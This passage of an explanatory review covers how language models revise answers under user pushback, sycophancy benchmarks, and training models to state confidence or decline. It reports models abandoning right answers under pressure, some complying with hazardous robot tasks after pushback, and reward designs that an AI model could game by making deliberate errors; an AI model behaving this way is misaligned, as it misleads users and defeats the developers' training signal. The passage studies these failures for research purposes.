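Switching can also make sense without a check, if the first answer was not the one the model's information favoured. Suppose the same model samples its first answer in proportion to its credences and then answers every challenge with "Saturn", its top answer. It is right 46% of the time at first and 60% afterwards, giving up 22% of its right answers and correcting 44% of its wrong ones. A model that always starts with its top answer would only become less accurate by switching without new work.

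### Comparing the two rates of change

In the FlipFlop experiment, an early test from 2023, Laban and colleagues had models do classification tasks, then challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" As Saadat and Nemzer recount, the models often changed their answers, and accuracy often fell. Laban and colleagues attributed this to sycophancy learned in post-training.

Saadat and Nemzer found the following on their 200 questions (the percentages follow from their counts):

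| Model | First answers right | "Are you sure?": right answers dropped | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers dropped | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 7 (23%) | 14 (8%) | 11 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 10 (14%) | 93 (71%) | 11 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 6 (9%) | 30 (23%) | 11 (16%) |
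| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 12 (9%) | 14 (19%) | 18 (14%) |

Only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly selective under both challenges. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers, but after "You are wrong!" it gave up fewer than a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its right answers after "Are you sure?" but gave up 93 of 131 after "You are wrong!"

The benchmark's headline score does not measure this selectivity. A model gets one point for each right answer, whether it comes before or after the challenge, so dropping a right answer earns as much as correcting a wrong one. Dividing the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100, which equals the average of accuracy before and after the challenge. GPT-5.2 was right on 66.5% of questions before "Are you sure?" and 33.5% after it, so it scored 50. Llama 4 Scout dropped only six right answers but scored 38, because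 it had fewer right to begin with.

The two rates in the table are more informative, but they leave out wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers. Those changes would also warn the user that the first answer might be wrong. Even if GPT-5.2 had changed all 67 of its wrong answers after "Are you sure?", 72 of the 139 changes would have replaced a right answer, so a change would have given the user no good reason to think that the first answer was wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, at least seven of every nine changes replaced a wrong answer.

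A single rate of "sycophancy" has a similar problem, because it combines corrections with changes from right to wrong. *PARROT* (2025) summarises SycEval, a test with mathematical and medical questions in which models changed their answers under pressure in about 58% of cases. Most of those changes were from wrong to right.

Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, define an index that does measure selectivity:

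selective deference = (share of right rebuttals accepted − share of wrong rebuttals accepted + 1) / 2

A model that accepts every rebuttal scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts none. A model scores 1 only if it accepts all the right rebuttals and none of the wrong ones.

### Tests of newer models

The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lack a baseline, which matters because a model might change some answers after any second message. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with and without the user's pushback and calculated the difference between the two rates of change. Their October study covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and about 760,000 replays.

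Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions about a program that repeatedly updates two counters. The question was whether one counter would be past a given threshold after a certain number of rounds. There are only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. The gap was 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 65 when the user mildly disputed the answer. This seems to be because it recalculated. Without pushback, 15% of its second replies contained written calculations. With four of the six civil wordings of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer.

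When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. It switched sides 98% of the time when its reply contained no written calculations. A user could not tell just from how often the two models changed their answers that one was correcting itself and the other was giving in.

Recalculating has limits, though. In another experiment, Huang and Zhang inserted a full calculation into the conversation as if Sonnet 4.6 had written it. When that calculation contained one error, the model was less likely to abandon the wrong result under mild challenges than when only the result appeared. It still corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of replies to two such challenges, and abandoned a sound one in only 6% and 4%. On new problems, it was less clear that a sound calculation protected a right answer.

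The researchers also used 240 short moral scenarios with no answer key. Models' rankings by how much they moved when a user stated an opinion were essentially uncorrelated with their rankings when a user disputed the answer (−0.01). Compared with no pushback, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated an opinion and 5 points more often when the user disputed the answer. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differed in which wordings made them give up right answers, so testing a model with one wording is little help in predicting how it will react to another.

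Models were also much more likely to change verdicts they had given less consistently. Averaged over ten models, the effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's 21 repeated answers were split than on those where they all agreed. This is the desired pattern if inconsistent answers are more often wrong. But Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts also shifted by 17.5 points on scenarios where its answers had been unanimous. Opus 5's verdicts did not shift on either kind of scenario, and there is no answer key to show how often they should have.

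The most recent evidence comes from *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark in which a user asks models to perform hazardous tasks in settings ranging from ordinary chat to direct control of a robot. When a model declined, the user first reassured it, then appealed to authority and finally repeated the request. Among episodes where the model had declined, this pushback led to the hazardous action in 10% of those in chat and 22% of those where the model controlled the robot step by step. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 robot-control episodes, but complied after pushback in 54 more. The GPT models never complied after pushback, in 1,131 episodes. Refusing was the right response to these tasks, so the results do not show whether the GPT models would also change a mistaken refusal.

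### When the user suggests another answer

A suggestion such as "I think it's Jupiter" gives the model a specific answer to assess, even without evidence. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models assess such suggestions on medical questions. A model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it rightly chose "none of the above", the researchers offered another option and asked whether it would switch. The new option was right in some conversations and wrong in others.

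| Model | MedQA: wrong suggestions accepted | MedQA: right suggestions accepted | JAMA cases: wrong suggestions accepted | JAMA cases: right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 93.1% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 92.0% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 91.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.7% | 60.5% | 38.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.2% | 47.7% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
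| Average of all 17 | 36.3% | 65.7% | 47.7% | 70.6% |

(The JAMA cases are complex real cases from medical journals.)

Most of the models Guo and colleagues tested were clearly more likely to accept right suggestions than wrong ones, although many accepted far too many wrong ones. On the selective deference index, GPT-5.2 would score 0.94 on MedQA and 0.86 on the JAMA cases. Guo and colleagues conclude that most models tend towards "blind switching", which means accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. This overstates their results, because only five models came close to it: the two smallest, with a billion parameters each, and Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion.

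The Qwen3 results may not reflect a real tendency. In a longer version of the test, a model started with the right answer and had to keep it as the researchers offered each wrong one in turn. All three larger Qwen3 models kept it about 6% of the time on MedQA and about 13% on the other two datasets. A coin flip at every step would give 6.25% over four steps and 12.5% over three. Those models were much more accurate when they saw all the options at once, so an error in parsing their replies is a plausible explanation.

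The longer test also shows that models keep a right answer more easily than a refusal to choose. GPT-5.2 ended with the right answer on 89.8% of MedQA questions, almost the same as the 90.5% it got right when it could see all the options. When every option was wrong, it kept "none of the above" as its answer on only 69.5% of questions. A model that correctly rejects the options may therefore still accept one if the user keeps suggesting more.

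Dunlap and colleagues tested suggestions that came with an argument. They gave OpenAI models two introductory physics problems, made it look as if each model had already argued for one answer, and had the user argue for another. One problem was to find the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp, and the best answer treats the ball as a hollow sphere. On its own, GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning effort never gave that answer in 40 attempts. It chose that answer in 67% of the conversations, and either the user or the model's supposed earlier turn had argued for it in two thirds of them. A model may therefore recognise a good argument that it did not produce itself. Newer models and those using more reasoning effort were generally less sycophantic, but two problems are too few to generalise from.

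In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven widely used assistants on multiple-choice questions and found that a model willing to change its answer could not necessarily tell right corrections from wrong ones.

### When the user supplies evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of DCPO, measured two rates in the same models. Unsupported yielding is the share of right first answers that a model drops under pressure, and rational updating is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects when given evidence.

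The tests used TruthfulQA, PopQA (questions about obscure people and places), EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims that require several facts) and AQuA (algebra problems with five choices). In the pressure test, the user suggested a specific wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", which is stronger pressure than asking the question alone. In the evidence test, the user supplied a "reference note", such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. In a third version, the user presented the same text as their own opinion.

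The table shows rates before any additional training, averaged over the four datasets:

| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with a reference note | Wrong answers corrected with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

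Qwen3-8B was easily the best of the four models at doing both, keeping most of its right answers and correcting more than half of its wrong ones when it had a note. All four models corrected fewer answers when the same text appeared as the user's opinion instead of a note. The content was equally good in both cases, though it is generally sensible to trust a reference more than an unsourced claim.

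The evidence always supported the right answer, so a model could succeed by copying from it. For the question of which state has Magdeburg as its capital, the evidence was that Magdeburg is the capital of Saxony-Anhalt. The test therefore does not show that a model can find its own error or would reject misleading evidence. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover false and conflicting evidence.

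The two rates alone also do not separate judgement from a readiness to change answers, because one covers only right answers under pressure and the other only wrong answers with evidence. On the true-or-false claims, a model that reversed its answer after every message would score 100% on both. Showing the same notes after right answers would reveal how much of the apparent updating is a reaction to being questioned.

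### Training for both behaviours

Ma and colleagues then used DPO, the preference training described earlier, to train each model on three sets of examples. The first taught it to keep right answers under pressure, the second taught it to accept evidence, and the third combined the two. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Ideally, yielding falls and updating rises.

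| Dataset | Pressure training: yielding | Pressure training: updating with a note | Combined training: yielding | Combined training: updating with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist pressure made it give up fewer right answers, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell by 53.7 points when it had a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented the text as an opinion. On PopQA, the same training made the model better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, even though it included no examples of accepting evidence.

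Combined training largely repaired the damage for this model. It improved both behaviours on three of the four datasets, but yielding rose on AQuA. Results were mixed on one dataset for Gemma-3-4B, two for Llama-3.2-3B and three for Qwen3-8B. These counts somewhat overstate the conflict, because they include any worsening, however small. In Gemma's one mixed result, on EX-FEVER, updating fell by 0.5 points while yielding fell by 15.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses gave mixed results in 6 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 7 for DPO.

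Qwen3-8B already resisted pressure well, but DPO meant to strengthen that resistance made it yield more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Developers should therefore measure both rates before training, since a model that already does well may not need it and may get worse.

### Why the two behaviours are hard to separate

One possible reason for the conflict is that models use many of the same internal components to respond to pressure and to evidence. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed when a follow-up message changed the relative probability of the right answer and a wrong one. They then compared the 50 neurons that contributed most when the message applied pressure with the 50 that contributed most when it gave evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 were the same, depending on the model. Two randomly selected sets of 50 would almost never overlap.

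To test whether these components affect the answer, they also copied the activations of the 5,000 highest-ranked ones from a conversation with a follow-up message into one without it. On PopQA, this reproduced 63% to 85% of the message's effect on the relative probabilities.

Pressure and evidence also changed the model's activations in similar ways on average. The average cosine between the two changes was 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model and dataset (0 would mean unrelated directions). But both changes were measured against no message at all, so some of the similarity may come from receiving any follow-up. A neutral message would have been a better baseline.

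If the directions overlap, pushing a model away from yielding will also push it away from updating. The researchers tried to avoid this by subtracting from each direction its projection onto the other, which removes the shared part. They then used what remained to adjust the activations while the model answered. They called an adjustment selective if it improved updating in both versions of the evidence test without increasing yielding. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective adjustments from 5 to 10 out of 36.

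These gains are modest. The experiment used only 120 test questions from TruthfulQA, and the best result for Llama-3.1-8B after separation, a 9.4-point fall in yielding, corresponds to about five answers. The researchers also chose the best settings after trying many, so the gains would probably be smaller on new questions. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

### Rewarding a second attempt

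Persuasion-balanced training, introduced by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in 2024, uses conversations in which one model tries to persuade another, and trains models to accept good suggestions and resist bad ones. SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method from the same year, has a model attempt a problem twice and rewards it for improving its answer on the second attempt.

Suppose a developer always follows the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" and rewards only a right second answer. As in RLVR, the model then gets the most reward by always giving the answer it thinks most likely the second time, however low its confidence, so the user would learn nothing by just asking whether it is sure. The model can do better only if it uses the second turn to find something new, as Sonnet 4.6 did by recalculating.

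A bonus for corrections encourages more checking, but it can also reward deliberate mistakes. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and let the reward be

r₂ + b(r₂ − r₁)

where b is the size of the bonus. A model that can reliably solve a problem earns 1 by answering correctly twice. If it gives a wrong answer first and then corrects it, it earns 1 + b. A developer can remove this incentive by also giving a right first answer a reward larger than b, or by preventing the first answers from moving far from those of the original model.

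Training for accuracy alone does not seem to teach a model when to revise. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of training Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model first learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, then trained on its own correct solutions, and finally trained with DPO to favour correct solutions over incorrect ones. Accuracy on 5,000 test reactions rose from 1.2% before training to 31.0%, 38.9% and 42.8% after each successive stage.

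They then responded to each answer, right or wrong, in several ways. The table shows the results after the first and last stages. "New attempt" means asking the question again in a new conversation.

| Follow-up | Stage 1: right answers dropped | Stage 1: wrong answers corrected | Stage 3: right answers dropped | Stage 3: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review | 5.7% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
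| Mild doubt | 10.6% | 2.8% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Told it was wrong | 31.0% | 6.3% | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| New attempt | 41.8% | 17.2% | 25.1% | 17.4% |

After the second stage, the model dropped 21.5% of its right answers when told it was wrong, so the third stage made it more accurate but less likely to keep its right answers when challenged. Correcting a wrong answer is harder here than in a true-or-false test because the model has to find the right molecule among many possibilities. It can also replace one wrong answer with another, and the low correction rates do not show how often it did so.

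Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the model rarely saw useful revision during training. Only 11% of the stronger model's explanations contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", possibly because that model could see the right product while writing them. The researchers suggest training on failed attempts together with a diagnosis of the error and a successful recovery, but they have not yet tested this.

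### Whether prompts alone help

Prompts can make models more resistant to pressure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that having a model answer from a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates. However, *PARROT* describes another benchmark in which system prompts could slightly increase sycophancy.

Giving a model an estimate of its own confidence may also help. In *Firm or Fickle?* (2025), Li, Miao and colleagues tested eight kinds of challenge, including insults, claims of expertise and appeals to what most people think. Their method, CARG, estimates confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and uses that estimate when generating later replies. They report that this made answers more stable without reducing accuracy. But they tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so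 they could not measure whether its wrong answers also became harder to change.

In the chemistry study, Aneesh and colleagues added an instruction to the original question, asking the model to consider alternatives, to think more or to commit to its first well-supported answer. None of the instructions significantly improved accuracy after any of the three training stages, and most lowered it slightly, by up to one percentage point. After the first stage, asking the model to consider alternatives raised the number of phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but accuracy did not change significantly.

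For the fully trained chemistry model, asking the question again in a new conversation worked better than telling the model its answer was wrong. Asking again corrected 17.4% of wrong answers, compared with 6.4%, and lost 25.1% of right answers, compared with 32.3%. Taking the most common of nine separate answers raised accuracy from 41.6% to 54.0%.

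## Stating confidence or declining to answer instead of varying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These answers meet the goal of varying when wrong, but someone who asked only once would have seen one date and no sign that the next attempt would produce another.

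The main objection to this goal is that most people ask a model a question only once, so they won't see its answers vary. A model that is unsure should therefore say so in its answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives. The models they tested did this poorly.

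The alternatives also avoid the accuracy cost of sampling in proportion to credence. For a model with credences of 0.6 in Saturn, 0.3 in Jupiter and 0.1 in Uranus, the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Responses the user needs | Accuracy of one response | Answer key needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary answers in proportion to credence | at least two | 46% | yes, with CSR |
| Always answer "Saturn" and state 60% | one | 60% | with most methods |
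| Decline if credence is below 75% | one | no answer given | with most methods |

The advantage of agreement is that anyone can measure it without relying on what the model writes about itself. Stated confidence can shift with the wording of the request. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) tested three prompts that asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for its confidence on TriviaQA questions. The expected calibration error was 0.35 with a plain request, 0.31 when the model reasoned first, and 0.16 when the prompt asked for several candidate answers. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%, so the prompts mainly changed the stated confidence. Agreement among repeated samples did better than all three prompts, with a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an AUROC of 0.67 for the best prompt.

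A company could itself ask the model each question several times and show the user how many responses agreed. That would meet the objection, but each answer would cost several times as much, and an error that the model repeated every time would still look certain. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to give a similar signal in a single response.

### Training a model to state its confidence

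RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, has the model reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with the answer, and then write a confidence q between 0 and 1. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the response earns

reward = r − (q − r)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which measures how far the stated confidence was from the outcome. A model with a credence of 0.6 in Saturn does best by stating 0.6:

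| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If the model honestly states its credence c, its expected reward is c². That gives 0.36 for Saturn, 0.09 for Jupiter and 0.01 for Uranus, so the most likely answer also has the highest expected reward. The model therefore has no incentive to give an answer that is certain to be wrong. It would have one if the Brier score were the whole reward, because an honest "Saturn, 60%" would then earn −0.24 on average, while "the Moon, 0%" would earn zero.

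Some scoring rules are unsafe to combine with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, also favours honest reporting. But with the reward for correctness added, an honest "Saturn, 60%" would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is again less than "the Moon, 0%". A larger reward for correctness would fix this case, but a deliberate error would still score higher at some lower credence, because the logarithmic score has no lower limit. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards and reports that models do exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets.

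The main RLCR experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that leaves out some of the paragraphs needed to answer. The table also gives averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, others | ECE, others | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
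| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It was less successful at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On the same dataset, the average probability of the answer's tokens in the model trained only for correctness gave an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's, although it was badly calibrated.

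Discussing uncertainty makes the RLCR model's responses longer, at 249 tokens on average compared with 92 for the correctness-only model. Without that discussion, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same discussion reduced its calibration error just from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Repeating a question can still reveal that a model's stated confidence is too high. If a model says "Saturn, 80%" in one conversation and "Jupiter, 70%" in another, at least one figure must be too high, because only one planet can be right. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in competing answers added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they often added up to more, though the excess was smaller than for the correctness-only model.

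*Rewarding Doubt* uses the logarithmic score but avoids the incentive for deliberate errors by generating the answer first and treating it as fixed. It then rewards only the confidence, which the model writes as a whole number from 0 to 10. If the model's credence is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of −0.67, compared with −0.98 for stating 0.9 and −1.85 for stating 0.99. This reward is the log loss from pretraining with its sign reversed, applied to the stated confidence instead of the next token. A wrong answer given with complete certainty would receive a reward of minus infinity, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep the confidence slightly above 0 and below 1 when they calculate the reward.

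For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this training cut the calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86 without changing accuracy. A single response from the trained model therefore predicted correctness better than agreement among repeated samples from the original model. Yu and colleagues later got a higher average AUROC with CSR, but they used 16 samples per question. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but the calibration error stayed at about 0.29.

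### Reading confidence without having it written out

A model's stated confidence is itself randomly sampled, and models tend to use only a few round numbers. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted about 15 distinct confidence values from a model trained with RLCR on mathematics. The model often gave right and wrong answers the same number, and no cutoff can separate answers that share a number.

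Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has answered and discussed its uncertainty, a program looks at the probabilities of these two tokens for the next position and calculates

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6. The calculation involves no random draw and can give any value between 0 and 1. Training is also more direct, because CREDO can calculate how each weight in the network affects the confidence and adjust the weights to bring it closer to a target. With a written number, training can only reward or penalise whichever number the model happened to write. CREDO's target combines the response's own score with the group's success rate, as in DCPO.

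These are the mathematics results for Qwen3-8B, from one training run per method:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

RLCR lowered accuracy more here than in its own paper, and its average over three runs was still below GRPO's (68.2% compared with 70.6%). Most of CREDO's higher accuracy comes from a separate feature, which gives more weight in training to responses whose outcome differed from the model's confidence. Without this feature, CREDO's accuracy was 72.1%.

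Part of the benefit is available without new training. When Fan and colleagues replaced the confidence number the model wrote with an average over the digits it might have written, the GRPO-trained model's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 across three runs. This calculation requires token probabilities, so users of a commercial chatbot would benefit only if the company displayed the result.

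### Turning agreement into words

A developer can also measure agreement among a model's responses in advance and teach the model to report it, without needing an answer key. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, drew ten responses to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each response, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, and had another model rewrite the response with a phrase matching that share. A share above 0.9 became "certain", 0.55 to 0.70 became "likely" and 0.2 to 0.3 became "unlikely". They fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten responses.

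They measured how well the phrases matched actual agreement, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. Training raised OLMo2 13B's score on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the original model to express uncertainty gave 0.58. The trained model scored almost as well on two other datasets. Its answers still varied about as much as before, so a user could judge its uncertainty by asking again as well as by reading the hedge.

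The wording can mislead, though. One response was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which sounds more like a denial than a tentative answer. On PopQA, 54% of the responses described the answer they gave as impossible or almost impossible. Such a sentence is misleading or false if the named person is the right answer. Eikema and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most a few percentage points, but their measure only checks whether the right name appears in the response, so it would count these sentences as correct.

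Hedges based on agreement also fail when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. This method would teach the Llama model that named George Carlin in all 16 responses to call that wrong answer certain.

Counting correct responses instead of matching ones would avoid this, but it requires an answer key. Cacioli (2026) tried it on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, after pre-registering the methods and the criteria for success. Before training, the model gave close to the maximum confidence on 98% of test questions, and its AUROC was 0.55. Cacioli drew ten responses to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number of correct ones into a confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by that confidence.

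The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including all 729 on which none of the ten responses was right. All ten were right on 87% of the remaining questions, so the model could match nearly every training example by always stating 95% confidence. After training, AUROC had fallen to 0.51 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rules, these results mean the project should stop.

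Cacioli then trained again on all 2,000 questions, a run the plan had not included. AUROC rose to 0.77. In a control run with the confidence figures shuffled among the questions, it was 0.50, so the improvement depended on matching each figure to its question. But the model wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%, so both figures were too extreme. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because the model was now learning to repeat wrong answers. The improvement shows that the filter caused much of the original failure, but it comes from a single run on a small model and needs repeating.

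Cacioli compares the 0.77 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. The ten-sample score is the number of correct responses, which requires the answer key to count, so the comparison is a misleading guide to agreement among the samples.

A success rate also describes a question, while users usually want to know how likely the answer they received is to be right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call matching confidence to the success rate "capability calibration" and matching it to the correctness of a particular answer "response calibration". If the model with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 samples its answers in proportion, it should expect to be right 46% of the time on such questions, whichever planet it names. Its confidence in "Saturn" should be 60% and in "Jupiter" 30%, so a user who read "Jupiter, 46%" would trust the answer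 too much. The success rate is more useful for deciding how many responses to draw, and Yang and colleagues show that it predicts the benefit of repeated attempts better than the result of any one response does.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom decline because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On these benchmarks, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Adding a few tests for false answers would not change this incentive much, so Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the main benchmarks changed.

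They propose stating a threshold t in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With credence c, answering earns (c − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if c is above t. For a credence of 0.6 in Saturn:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "Saturn" |
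|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

This rule is closely related to RLCR. Multiplying every score by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If a model states a confidence q and a program keeps the answer whenever q is above the threshold t, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is qr − q²/2, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Twice that is 2qr − q², which equals r − (q − r)², the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its reward in this way. Training a model to state its confidence with this reward therefore prepares it for every threshold.

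Training a model to follow a threshold in the prompt proved harder. In an earlier attempt called ERT, the model declined about equally often whatever the threshold was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also caused trouble for CSR. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right and four are wrong. Whether the penalty set by the threshold is 1 or 9, each right rollout ends up with +1 and each wrong one with −1, so the threshold has no effect. The same happens if four rollouts are wrong and four decline. The size of the penalty matters only in groups with all three outcomes, and these were rare.

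Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Questions with high thresholds would then dominate training because of their large penalties, so RLEC gradually scales down all the rewards for those questions. Multiplying the three rewards by the same number does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 made Qwen3-4B-Base decline 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer every time, the model was about as accurate as one trained on correctness alone. On AIME problems, raising the threshold reduced wrong answers much faster than right ones.

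An accuracy of 81% is still below the requested 90%, and the shortfall was much larger on the obscure facts in SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the threshold. The average threshold was 45%, so only about 8% of the answers the model gave there were right. Declining to answer would help most on such questions.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with an RLCR model plus a program that removed answers with too low a stated confidence. RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy at both model sizes, but its overall score was better with 30 billion parameters and worse with 4 billion. A system that states its confidence lets each user choose a threshold after seeing the answer. For example, a quiz player would want to hear "Saturn, 60%", while someone checking a textbook might ignore it.

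### What "I don't know" does to the goal

If a model says "I don't know" every time someone asks for Kalai's birthday, it is stable without being wrong. This is better than giving three different false dates, because even a person who asks only once is warned. So when a model's information doesn't support any answer well enough, it should consistently decline rather than vary its answers. Variation is still useful for wrong answers that the model gives anyway.

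Testers also have to measure stability differently when a model can decline to answer. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly every time and declines the other half every time. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, every question has an agreement rate of 1, so agreement predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.5, even though every answer the user receives is right. The tester should exclude refusals from the calculation and report how often the model declines, since a model could otherwise look reliable by answering almost nothing.

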